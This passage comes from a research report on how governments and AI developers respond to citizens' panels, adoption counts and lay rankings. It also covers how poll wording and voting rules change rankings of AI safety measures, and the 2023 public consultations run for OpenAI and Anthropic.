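| Did the result suit the sponsor? | Unexpected but affordable | Against the pledge on two reactors, for the wider phase-out | No |
| Response | Renewables in utilities' plans, then a state requirement | Construction resumed; no further reactors | Referendum proposed, then plan dropped |
| How long it lasted | Requirement written into law, with a 2009 target | Construction went ahead; a later government approved more reactors | Plan still dead in mid-2017 |

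The sponsor's commitment beforehand fits these responses better than the length of deliberation does. Moon had promised to follow the panel and reversed his policy within two days. Weatherill had kept the decision for himself and took seven months to give up a plan that two-thirds of his jurors had rejected outright. Length does not explain the responses, because the South Australian jurors spent the most days together and got the most grudging reply, while the Texans met for a weekend at most and saw their views enter the utilities' plans.

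But sponsors choose what to promise, and a government is more likely to bind itself when it can accept either answer, as Moon could. Weatherill hoped for a new industry and had more to lose from a "no", so his weaker promise may have reflected the same reluctance that later slowed his response. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a promise from the reasons for making it.

In Texas, the regulator's oversight partly substituted for a promise to act on the results. Luskin and colleagues believe that the utilities took the results seriously partly because they knew the Commission was watching. A similar arrangement for AI would require developers to consult a panel and submit the result to an authority that could reject their safety plans. Texas later dropped its planning requirement, which removed this reason for utilities to ask customers what they wanted.

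South Australia's plan also failed, although nobody had promised to obey the jury. It needed the support of both main parties, and one of them withdrew. A panel that wants to stop a project may need to persuade only one indispensable backer. Citizens who want a new licensing system for AI have a harder task, because a majority of legislators has to vote for it and later governments have to keep it.

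## Counting how many citizens' proposals governments adopt

A case study can trace how a government reached a decision, but people tend to write about unusual cases. Other researchers have taken whole lists of citizens' proposals and counted how many the authorities adopted. Roughly half to three-quarters of the proposals became policy in some form in Brussels, in Spanish towns and after a French climate convention. However, governments had often already planned the same measures, and they were much readier to adopt proposals that cost little.

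### How researchers match proposals to policy

Researchers usually check whether each of a panel's proposals appears in a later law or plan, and count a match in either wording or intention. Vrydagh points out that this takes far less time than a case study, so researchers can use it to compare many panels.

However, a match between a proposal and a policy does not prove that the panel had any influence. Suppose a panel on AI proposes ten safety measures, six of which are already in the governing party's manifesto. If parliament passes only those six, the panel scores 60%, the same as it would have scored if nobody had read its report.

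### The Brussels mobility panel

In autumn 2017 the Brussels regional parliament brought together 40 randomly selected residents for four days. They produced 74 ideas about getting around the city while officials were drafting a ten-year mobility plan called Good Move. Vrydagh looked for each idea in the first version of the plan, which the regional government adopted in April 2019, and in the final version of March 2020.

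On a yes-or-no count, 48 of the 74 ideas (64.9%) were in the first version of the plan and 55 (74.3%) were in the final one. Vrydagh then separated full matches from partial ones. For example, the citizens wanted to replace parking spaces with trees, and the plan mentioned this without a target or any means of doing it. They also wanted the police to pay more attention to road safety, and the plan included a small bicycle unit. The final plan contained 41 ideas (55.4%) in full and another 16 in part. That total of 57 is two more than the yes-or-no count, but it is probably correct, because adding the 17 ideas that left no trace gives 74.

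Vrydagh read the 2014 coalition agreement and the election programme of the mobility minister's party to find out what the government had wanted beforehand. The table shows what happened to the ideas in the first version of the plan.

| Citizens' ideas | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on the agenda (31) | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| On the agenda, but the citizens added something (13) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
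| New (30) | 7 | 6 | 17 |

Nearly two-thirds of the ideas already on the agenda went into the plan in full, compared with less than a quarter of the new ones. Even the seven new ideas may not have come from the panel. Vrydagh interviewed seven people who had organised the panel or handled its results, and the officials who drafted the plan could not recall learning anything new from the citizens. "I have discovered nothing," one said of the content. As transport specialists, they may not like to admit that they learned from lay people, and the interviews took place more than three years after the panel. But the officials had never published an agenda of their own, so they could easily have known about an idea that was missing from the minister's manifesto.

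The rise from 64.9% to 74.3% is misleading too. The interviewees said the plan's basic content did not change between the two versions. The final version had a longer section explaining the reasons for the plan, which gave Vrydagh more text to match.

The interviews also revealed an influence that comparing texts could not have shown. When officials began work on the plan in 2016, supporters of the car were getting a lot of press coverage, and several parties were reluctant to change anything. The panel's report allowed the minister's staff to tell those parties that ordinary residents wanted a change. One of the staff thought this had helped to win them over, although public opinion was moving in the same direction anyway. The panel may therefore have helped the ideas officials already had more than its own. The regional parliament was pleased enough with the experiment that two years later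 it changed its rules to create committees in which randomly selected citizens sit with elected members.

Governments can have good-faith reasons for following a proposal only in part. The citizens proposed a toll that only people from outside Brussels would pay. The minister's staff believed European law ruled this out, and officials preferred a charge per kilometre for all drivers. Vrydagh could not establish whether the legal objection was sincere or an excuse.

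Poole and Elstub (2025), in *Mini-publics and policy impact analysis*, try to capture such changes by following each recommendation through government. They applied their method to a citizens' assembly on social care that British House of Commons committees had commissioned. They record whether the authorities accepted, rejected or ignored each recommendation, and whether the authorities reinterpreted it. Reinterpretation would matter for AI because a request for outside testing of models could become a rule that lets developers choose and pay their own testers.

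### What Spanish towns did with 571 proposals

The largest of these counts comes from local government in Spain. Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, checked whether local authorities had acted on proposals, since officials can accept an idea and then do nothing. They sampled up to 20 proposals from each of 39 participatory processes held in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid from 2007 to 2011. In 2014 they used official records, press reports and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to each one. They dropped the proposals on which important witnesses contradicted each other, which left 571.

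The authorities had carried out about 35% of the proposals in full and 31% in part or in a changed form. They had rejected or never acted on another 31%, and information was missing for the rest. Three of the 39 processes had no proposal carried out in full, and only four had all of them carried out.

Font and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature of a proposal mattered when the others stayed the same.

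| Feature of the proposal | Chance of full adoption | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Fits existing policy | 42% | 24% |
| Challenges existing policy | 26% | 40% |
| Lowest cost | 49% | 21% |
| Highest cost | 24% | 44% |
| Outside funding available | 49% | 21% |
| No outside funding | 31% | 36% |
| Full support from both ruling politicians and officials | 46% | 20% |
| Full support from only one group or neither | 17% | 50% |

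Internal support made the biggest difference. The estimate of its effect may be too high, because people asked in 2014 whether they had backed a proposal probably remembered being more supportive of those that had gone ahead. Font and colleagues concede that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without citizen participation.

Proposals from better-run processes were also more likely to be adopted. A proposal had a 45% chance of full adoption if the organisers used facilitators, good information and outside consultants, and a 24% chance if they used none of these. Better preparation may produce more usable proposals, but an authority that pays for these things probably also intends to use the results. The town's size and wealth made no detectable difference.

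Many of these processes were not mini-publics. The sample consisted of 14 strategic planning exercises, eight participatory budgets, eight permanent bodies (mostly advisory councils) and nine temporary exercises such as workshops. In a participatory budget, residents decide how to spend money the council has already set aside. As one would expect, these proposals did best, with a 51% chance of full adoption against 30% for the rest. The main results held when Font and colleagues left the budgets out. Most proposals were modest, such as a walking trail from a town's castle or a centre to help small businesses get started.

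*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites a 2020 OECD report with figures for 55 mini-publics. About four in ten had all their recommendations implemented, five in ten had some and one in ten had none. These figures can't be compared directly with the Spanish percentages, which look much worse, because the OECD counted panels rather than individual proposals. A panel that makes two recommendations can far more easily have all of them implemented than one that makes fifty.

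### Rival counts for the French climate convention

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 randomly selected citizens, after a planned rise in fuel tax set off the "yellow vest" protests. Their task was to find socially fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to put their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The citizens met for seven sessions and presented 149 proposals in June 2020. According to the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*, the president committed to 146 of them, or 98%.

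Researchers have since arrived at much lower figures, which also differ from each other.

| Count | Adopted unchanged | Adopted in a changed form | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, counted the measures in the climate bill that the government sent to parliament and those that ministers had taken directly. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, looked at the longer term, so part of the difference between the counts comes from proposals the government adopted later. But the longer researchers wait, the harder it is to attribute policies to the citizens, because governments acquire other reasons to act on the climate.

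The rest of the difference probably comes from judgments about individual measures. The citizens wanted to ban billboards from public spaces, while the government planned to ban outdoor billboards larger than 10.5 square metres and have illuminated advertising switched off from 1 to 6 a.m. A March 2021 table from the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) lists the proposal as "partially implemented". A stricter coder could have called it rejected, since smaller billboards would stay. The citizens also wanted to make ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime, and Natura Sciences, an environmental news site, reports that the government reduced it to a lesser offence.

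The government judged its own record more generously. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that ministers considered partly or fully carried out but that were missing from the 2021 budget bill, where the campaign group thought they belonged. One was a proposal to promote compostable packaging. In response, the government cited funding for recycling and €80 million to help local councils deal with food and garden waste.

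Nobody in this dispute is entirely neutral, since ministers want a high count and campaigners have reason to prefer a low one. The European Climate Foundation commissioned the 2025 study, and a network devoted to climate assemblies published it. In February 2021, the convention's members rated the government's response 3 out of 10.

The kinds of proposals the government adopted are more informative than the number. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. Courant notes that the bill left out two of the boldest proposals, a tax on heavy cars and a ban on advertising polluting products. But some of the convention's recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before it met. If the government adopted one of these, that is much stronger evidence that the citizens made a difference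 than the overall percentages are.

All these counts give a new tax the same weight as a minor technical change. If a panel on AI made ten proposals and parliament passed eight small reporting rules but not licensing or outside testing, the panel would score 80%, even if its members cared most about the two that parliament left out. A lay ranking would let researchers check whether the government had adopted the citizens' top priorities or only the easy proposals.

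### Comparing conditions across cases

Some newer work examines when panels succeed. Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, reviewed 121 articles on climate and energy panels and studied cases in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. They stress the need for political commitment and for close links between a panel and the institutions that will use its advice.

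*The Policy Impacts of Public Participation*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Southampton, compares 35 British and Irish cases. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, scoring each case for six conditions, including whether left-wing politicians were in charge and whether the policy divided the parties, and looking for combinations that regularly accompany success. No single condition decided the outcome, but five combinations led to an impact on policy. One was a state-led process whose recommendations matched what the politicians already wanted. Proposals did better when public interest in the subject was very high or very low than when it was middling.

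Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so the 35 hand-picked cases leave many combinations untested. The thesis took its data largely from Participedia, but also drew on official evaluations. Participedia marked the 1999 Danish conference as having had an impact without identifying any policy the conference had changed.

A more basic problem also affects the Spanish study. If researchers count a panel as successful whenever the government adopts its proposals, they will find that panels succeed when they agree with the government. That finding helps predict which proposals will become law, but a panel may have changed nothing if all its proposals were already government policy.

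### What happens when a government ignores its panel

Governments might adopt more of a panel's unwelcome proposals if voters punished them for refusing. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested whether voters would in summer 2020, with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Most read invented newspaper articles about 50 randomly selected citizens who had recommended two ways of spending €10 million on transport. Depending on the version, the government then adopted both, one or neither. Others read that the government had decided without a panel.

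The table shows how opinions differed from those of people who read that the government had decided internally, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Panel's advice adopted in full | Panel's advice ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | No clear effect | −0.24 |

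Ignoring a panel was therefore worse for the government than never having asked one. Adopting one of the two recommendations also seemed to lower support, by 0.15 to 0.32 points, although Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory. If it holds up, sponsors risk losing support even when they adopt some of a panel's recommendations, which is the most common outcome for real panels.

The effects are modest, and nobody knows how long they last, because people answered the questions straight after reading. The sample contained too many men, older people, graduates and people interested in politics. Outside the study, voters can resent how a panel is treated only if they have heard of it, and most Danes were unfamiliar with the consensus conferences in 1995.

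Voters also generally don't want panels to have the final say. Bächtiger's *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which people compared different panel designs. In all three countries, they were very reluctant to give a panel binding power, and they wanted safeguards such as a large membership or large majorities for its recommendations. The two findings are compatible, because people can want politicians to decide and still object when politicians ask for advice and then ignore it.

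### The odds for costly safety measures

A safety measure such as licensing would be expensive and would break with existing policy in most places. The Spanish results suggest that these disadvantages together could greatly reduce its chance of adoption. In the model that Font and colleagues used, challenging existing policy multiplies a proposal's odds of full adoption by about 0.41, and having a high cost rather than none multiplies them by about 0.23. If a proposal that costs nothing, fits existing policy and has full internal support has an even chance of full adoption, a costly proposal that challenges existing policy but has the same support has a chance of about 9%. If it also loses the full support of either the ruling politicians or the officials, its chance falls to about 2%.

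These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts for AI. They rest on the assumption that each factor has the same effect whatever the others are. Font and colleagues wonder whether their results would hold for harder and more controversial decisions. The costs they measured fell on local councils, whereas most of the cost of licensing would fall on AI developers. A finance ministry might therefore object less than a Spanish town hall would, and the companies much more. The French convention is a closer parallel because it dealt with national policy and rules for business, and the government also preferred incentives to regulation there.

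"Existing policy" is also harder to identify for frontier AI. The US Congress has not yet passed any of the three main bills to regulate it, so a panel that asked for a federal licensing system would be challenging a lack of rules more than an established programme. Many members of Congress might not have taken a firm position. Vrydagh's comparison suggests that new ideas do worse than those already on the agenda, but the Brussels officials had been working on their plan for more than a year before the citizens met.

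## Experiments and polls on how stable lay rankings are

A lay ranking is stable if a different panel, list of options or voting rule would have produced much the same order. A legislator who acts on a panel's first priority assumes that the ranking reflects more than who was on the panel. In experiments, separate groups have agreed about most of a ranking but disagreed about rare disasters whose likelihood nobody knows. The list of options and the voting rule can change which option ranks first even when nobody's preferences change, and opinion polls on AI are just as sensitive to the options offered.

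### Ranking risks in small groups

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-tested method for getting lay groups to rank risks. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) complained that organisers of earlier rankings had described risks in widely varying ways and had not checked whether the results could be reproduced. In their method, experts define the risks, choose the characteristics that matter and describe each risk on a standardised summary sheet. Lay people then use the sheets to rank the risks. To test the method, the team invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks, so that every group could work from the same facts.

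Participants first rank the risks by overall judgment. Then they say how much each characteristic matters to them, such as the number of deaths or people's control over their exposure, and the researchers calculate a second ranking from the answers. If the two rankings are similar, the participants' ranking probably reflects their values and not just a first impression.

The first evaluation involved 218 professional risk managers, not lay people. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, found that the two orders were reasonably consistent and that different groups ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which characteristics mattered most. Consistency and agreement were both lower for "high-variance" risks, roughly those with a wide spread of possible outcomes.

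Lay people produced similar results. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004), 23 lay participants ranked ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county, and their agreement rose during the exercise. In China, five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) reports that their agreement also rose, with only hints of cultural differences.

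Three American workshops in autumn 2012 tested more directly whether different lay groups would produce different rankings. A total of 26 people ranked ten threats to the United States, from hurricanes to oil spills. Pandemic influenza came first in two workshops and second in the other, and cyber-attacks on infrastructure came ninth or tenth in all three. But a terrorist nuclear explosion came first in one workshop, third in another and sixth in the last. Some participants argued that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought such an attack was bound to happen eventually.

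Loss of control over an advanced AI system raises the same difficulty, because there is no record of past disasters from which to estimate how likely it is. If panels on AI behaved like these workshops, they would disagree most about the risk that the strictest safety measures are meant to prevent.

In the 2012 workshops, participants' final rankings followed their group's ranking more closely than their own first ranking. Good arguments could explain this, but so could a wish to fit in, so rising agreement does not by itself show that people have learned something. Participants felt that the sessions had encouraged different points of view, but people who give way to a group may not notice themselves doing so.

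Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *2000 Progress Report*, argue that decision-makers need both the final ranking and a "thick description" of where participants agreed and disagreed and which risks are likely to cause problems.

All these groups ranked risks, not ways of reducing them. A panel might consider loss of control the worst risk from AI and still rank incident reporting above licensing because it thought reporting was more likely to work.

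### Six panels on one question

The National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 comes closer to policy. Panels in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California all considered the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. Each panel met for a weekend at the start of the month and another at the end, and wrote its own report by consensus. The 74 people who completed the process received $500 each. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) compared the six reports.

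| Panels | Shared recommendations and concerns |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | Effective regulation; more public information, education and deliberation |
| 5 of 6 | Fair access; treatment of disease before enhancement; monitoring and international safety standards; public and private investment |
| 4 of 6 | A formal role for ethicists; privacy; the role of health insurance |
| 3 of 6 | Military or terrorist uses; environmental harm; the right to refuse enhancement |

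The panels agreed a good deal, but they had read the same 61-page briefing, questioned the same experts and talked to each other in nine two-hour online sessions. Six panels working separately might well have agreed less.

Panels in all six places wanted effective regulation, but some wanted a new agency and others wanted a stronger Food and Drug Administration, the existing regulator of medicines. A legislator would not have learned which kind of regulation citizens wanted. The counts are also not a ranking, because a panel that left out privacy may have thought it unimportant or may have run out of time.

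Members also answered a questionnaire before and after the month of discussion. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) reports what they thought of five imaginary products.

| Product | Support, before → after | Opposition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Implants that detect disease early | 89% → 89% | 1% → 3% |
| Brain enhancements that receive information during sleep | 37% → 26% | 27% → 40% |
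| Drugs that prevent prisoners from escaping | 34% → 26% | 41% → 51% |
| Bionic eyes with extreme zoom | 32% → 29% | 14% → 36% |
| Implants that send information from one brain to another | 31% → 11% | 30% → 51% |

The medical implant ranked first by a wide margin before and after the discussions. The other four products started within six points of each other, and their order changed. Bionic eyes moved from fourth place to second even though support for them fell slightly. A funder with money for two products would therefore have chosen a different pair after the discussions, but second and third place were then only three points apart, or about two people.

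Whether support for insurance coverage dropped sharply or hardly moved also depended on how the organisers counted undecided members. Hamlett and colleagues write that the share who thought insurers should pay for most enhancements fell from 74% to 55%. Cobb, who kept undecided members in the count, reports a fall from 40% to 38%, while the share who thought individuals should pay rose from 14% to 32%. Excluding undecided members from Cobb's figures gives almost exactly the percentages that Hamlett and colleagues report.

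Some theorists fear that discussion pushes groups towards a more extreme version of whatever most members already thought. Cobb checked for this by comparing each panel's average opinion before and after discussion. On whether benefits outweigh risks, only one of the six panels moved further in its original direction, which is reassuring, though some of the averages are based on as few as seven people. Members' average score on six factual questions also rose from 4 to 5.3. But how much they knew did not explain how their opinions changed, and without a comparison group Cobb could not show that the discussions caused the changes.

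The organisers recruited volunteers through advertisements, and only 9% of the panellists were Republicans, compared with 27% of the public. Powell, Colin and colleagues (2010) found in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* that the panellists were also richer, better educated and more liberal than other Americans. Fourteen panellists worked for businesses involved with the technologies, although the organisers' own rules should have excluded them.

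The panel in Madison, Wisconsin, was even better educated than the rest. By the end, only one of its 14 members thought the risks of enhancement outweighed the benefits, compared with 33% of members elsewhere. At that rate, four or five Madison members would have thought so, so the gap is a difference of three or four people and could be chance. Still, a sponsor who had convened only the Madison panel would have heard a noticeably more optimistic answer. Larger groups can differ too, as the Texas utility polls did over whether efficiency or renewable energy should come first.

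Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, asked Madison members about the process. Most found the online sessions chaotic and felt that some of their key questions went unanswered. They regarded the Forum as a research project and doubted that it would have much political effect. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* reports that the Forum had no formal link to policy-makers, so they had reason for doubt. However, the organisers briefed the nanotechnology caucus in Congress a year later, and the Colorado members wrote an open letter to their representatives on their own initiative.

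Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009) were more positive in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum* and considered the exercise a proof of concept for consensus conferences across three time zones. It did show that Americans could hold such conferences on a national scale, but this does not establish that separate panels would reach the same conclusions.

### Twelve jurors and two voting rules

A sponsor who wants a ranking, as OpenAI did in a 2023 exercise, has to choose both the options to rank and a rule for counting the rankings. Suppose 12 jurors rank three AI safety measures as follows (the numbers are invented).

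| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Licensing | Outside testing | Incident reporting |
| 4 | Outside testing | Licensing | Incident reporting |
| 3 | Incident reporting | Outside testing | Licensing |

Here too, the winner depends on the counting rule. Licensing leads on first choices by 5 to 4, but testing wins by 16 points to 14 if a first choice earns two points and a second choice one.

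Suppose the sponsor takes incident reporting off the list because the law already requires it. The three jurors who preferred it switch to testing, which now beats licensing by 7 first choices to 5. Removing the least popular measure has changed the winner.

Adding a measure can also change the winner under the points rule. Suppose the sponsor keeps all three measures and adds a pause in training. The five supporters of licensing rank the pause second, and the other seven jurors rank it last. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, licensing gets 26 points, testing 23, reporting 13 and the pause 10. Licensing now wins, although no juror ranked the pause first or changed their ordering of the original three.

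Replacing one juror could matter as much. If a supporter of testing had replaced one of the five supporters of licensing, testing would have won the original count of first choices by 5 to 4.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule fully avoids such problems when there are three or more options. Any rule that always gives a consistent order and respects unanimous preferences must either let one person dictate the result or sometimes let a third option affect the order of the other two. A sponsor can still publish the full ballots so that others can try different rules. In the original example, pairwise comparisons would show that testing beats licensing by 7 to 5 and reporting by 9 to 3, which is a better argument for testing than its win on points alone.

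### Forced choices in an American poll

Polls on AI show how much the list of options matters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the United States on 10 and 11 June 2026. Six questions offered a choice between an option with required safeguards and an alternative, and respondents who chose neither were unsure.

| Option with safeguards | Alternative | Result |
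|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% to 24% |
| Local data centre with AI safeguards | Data centre without AI rules | 73% to 6% |
| Local data centre with AI safeguards | No data centre | 47% to 38% |

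When a separate question asked voters to choose between a ban and no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. A campaigner could therefore cite 63% support for banning more powerful AI, and an opponent could cite 21% from the same survey. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63% more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for a ban.

Support for keeping out data centres changed in the same way. It was 57% when the alternative was a centre with no AI rules and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards, although the ban was worded identically. Still, voters' answers on both subjects fit a consistent ranking, with safeguards first, a ban second and no rules last.

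The way the options were described probably raised support for standards. The standards option mentioned guardrails to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The ban would have lasted only until research proved the more powerful systems safe, so voters who chose standards over it were not rejecting every kind of pause.

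Small differences in how policies are described can also change their ranking. When voters were asked only whether they supported or opposed each measure, 71% backed mandatory safety testing before release, 65% a formal review before release, and 59% national-security testing by the government. These policies are similar, so a legislator who ranked them by support could be responding to differences in wording. Agreement was even higher for general statements about control. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question gave no details about how one would work or what it would cost.

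The Institute describes its work as independent research and polling. It wrote the questions itself, and its report presents the results as a majority for binding oversight. It says the questions used balanced wording and gave the strongest objection to each option, including slower innovation. It also paid the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, with similar results. The 2026 respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so the stated 4.2-point margin of error does not cover any differences between panel members and other voters.

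### Other lists and changing concern

Safety standards look much less urgent in polls that list AI alongside other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered the use of AI less important than problems such as war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This is compatible with the American result, because people can want strict rules for AI and still want their government to deal with several other problems first.

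Trippenbach and colleagues found a third, different ranking when they tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and human extinction came last in every demographic group. The test measured which messages might move people to act, but people may still want the government to prevent a risk they find remote. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise public support for regulation, so they had a practical interest in finding the most effective message.

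Evidence on how concern changes over time is mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people are worried about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady. Other polls they cite suggest that concern about harm from AI has declined, or that cautious optimism has grown. In some, worry about particular harms such as job losses and deepfakes has increased. These trends may all be real, since pollsters ask about different harms in different words.

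Attention can change much faster than opinion. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several well-publicised warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to AI. A panel that met that September might have ranked child protection higher than one that met in July. In the June 2026 survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, so priorities recorded now may soon be out of date.

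### What polls and panels can each show

A poll is much better than a small panel at showing how common a view is. If 60% of the public favoured licensing, a randomly chosen panel of 15 would still have a majority against it about one time in five. Among 1,000 randomly chosen people, this would almost never happen. A poll can also compare groups that would have only a few members on a panel. The AI Policy Institute found, for instance, that 50% of voters under 35 preferred mandatory review to voluntary review, against 65% of all voters. Pollsters can also measure the effect of wording by giving different people different versions of a question, as the Institute did for some of its questions.

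A panel can show what people want once they know more, and what conditions they would attach. The share of members with no opinion on whether the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 55% before the 2008 Forum to 3% afterwards. The share expecting mainly benefits rose from 23% to 46%, and the share expecting mainly risks rose from 6% to 28%. A poll of people who had not thought about the subject would have missed most of this disagreement. Panel members can also say that the options are badly defined and propose others, whereas the voters in the June survey could not ask who would carry out the required review or what would happen if a model failed it.

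*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares a ranking of homeland security risks made using the Carnegie Mellon method with a nationally representative survey, and concludes that deliberation produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias. That is a good reason to consult a panel about a complicated subject such as licensing. But most voters will never deliberate this way, and a legislator who adopts the panel's first choice will have to defend it to people who still hold the views recorded in the poll.

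## Public deliberations on AI and what their sponsors did with the results

Since 2023, AI companies, universities and governments have asked several thousand members of the public what they want from AI. Companies can act on the answers faster than a parliament because they write the rules for their own products. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, have both changed their rules after consulting the public. But most of the questions were about everyday use of AI. Only one exercise ranked safety concerns, including severe ones, and its sponsor replied in writing but made no specific commitments.

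Of the six exercises in the table, the Swiss assembly and the forum on AI agents come closest to mini-publics, because their participants received briefings, questioned experts and discussed the issues in groups.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What the sponsor promised | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking for OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Safety concerns, some of them severe | To take part, consider the findings and respond | A written reply without specific new steps |
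| Public constitution, Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | How a chatbot should behave | To train a model on the result | A trial model; one principle later added to Claude's rules |
| Collective alignment, OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Answers to sensitive requests | To compare people's views with its own rules | Some changes adopted, others deferred or rejected |
| Forum on AI agents, six companies, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Tasks that agents do for users | Nothing specific | Favourable comments from companies |
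| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 residents | AI in society | To use the proposals as a basis for debate | A published report |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident who wished to join | State policy on AI | To let the results help guide policy | Too early to say |

### A ranking of safety concerns for OpenAI

The closest thing so far to a lay ranking of AI safety concerns dates from June 2023. In *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, describes asking 1,000 people what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The participants matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would meet some of the participants and respond to the findings.

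The organisers wrote 92 statements, and participants added another 44 that passed moderation. Participants saw two statements at a time on a website and chose the one they preferred. The organisers gave every statement a Priority Score based on its wins and losses. A statement that won 40 comparisons and lost 20, for example, would score about 67 out of 100.

The 136 statements form 9,180 possible pairs, too many for one person to judge, so the ranking combines different people's votes on different pairs. Each statement's score also depends on which other statements are in the set. If the organisers had added a batch of unpopular statements, all the others would have won more often.

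| Statement, in short | Priority Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and do not over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for checking facts and detecting hate speech and planned violence | 64 |
| People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how it works | 63 |
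| People do not get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| AI is dangerous and needs regulation like that for nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| Regulations go, and AI runs wild | 20 |

The Project concluded that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". The last row supports this, but the comparison with nuclear weapons came third from the bottom. Participants disliked the strictest rules on the list almost as much as having few rules. American voters in June 2026 similarly preferred mandatory standards to both a ban and no regulation. Supporters of licensing could cite the second-ranked statement, while opponents could cite the low ranking of the nuclear weapons comparison.

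Participants wrote all five of the top statements. If authorship made no difference, this would happen only about once in 330 times, so a list written entirely by the organisers would probably have missed what people liked most. Some may have ranked highly because they are hard to oppose, since hardly anyone wants AI to hurt people. Participants' statements were also added later and probably appeared in fewer comparisons, which makes very high and very low scores more likely.

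The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they thought nobody could act on. One of their examples was the view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. The ranking therefore can't show how many people wanted developers to stop. Levidow made the same complaint about the panels on GM crops.

The Project also sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged their scores. Oversight, public understanding and governance came first, followed by misuse, and then performance and truthfulness. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth, ahead of discrimination, effects on jobs and the economy, and breaches of the law. In mid-2023, people already gave loss of control some priority, though less than they gave misuse.

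One of the report's four main findings was that people want to avoid over-reliance on AI. The evidence for this is weaker than its prominence suggests. The winning statement combined over-reliance with a second concern, poor understanding, and the category for AI's effects on people's thinking ranked only twelfth. Over-reliance came up again when six participants met OpenAI, and one of them compared it to the way people with satellite navigation stop memorising routes. But these six were volunteers whom the organisers had picked from the first few who replied.

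Rankings like this can also go out of date quickly. Attachment to chatbots ranked near the bottom in June 2023, but two years later, reports of suicides linked to AI led to a surge of searches for "AI regulation".

### OpenAI's reply

The organisers had hoped to learn which risks developers should build tests for, but participants mostly asked for better governance, which no test can provide. The EPSRC avoided this problem in 2008 by asking the public to rank only themes it could fund.

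The Collective Intelligence Project ended up with six recommendations for AI companies:

- monitor a model's effects after its release
- develop tests for over-reliance
- show that they enforce their rules on acceptable use
- share data on how people use the models
- explain the technology in plain language
- create forums for public input

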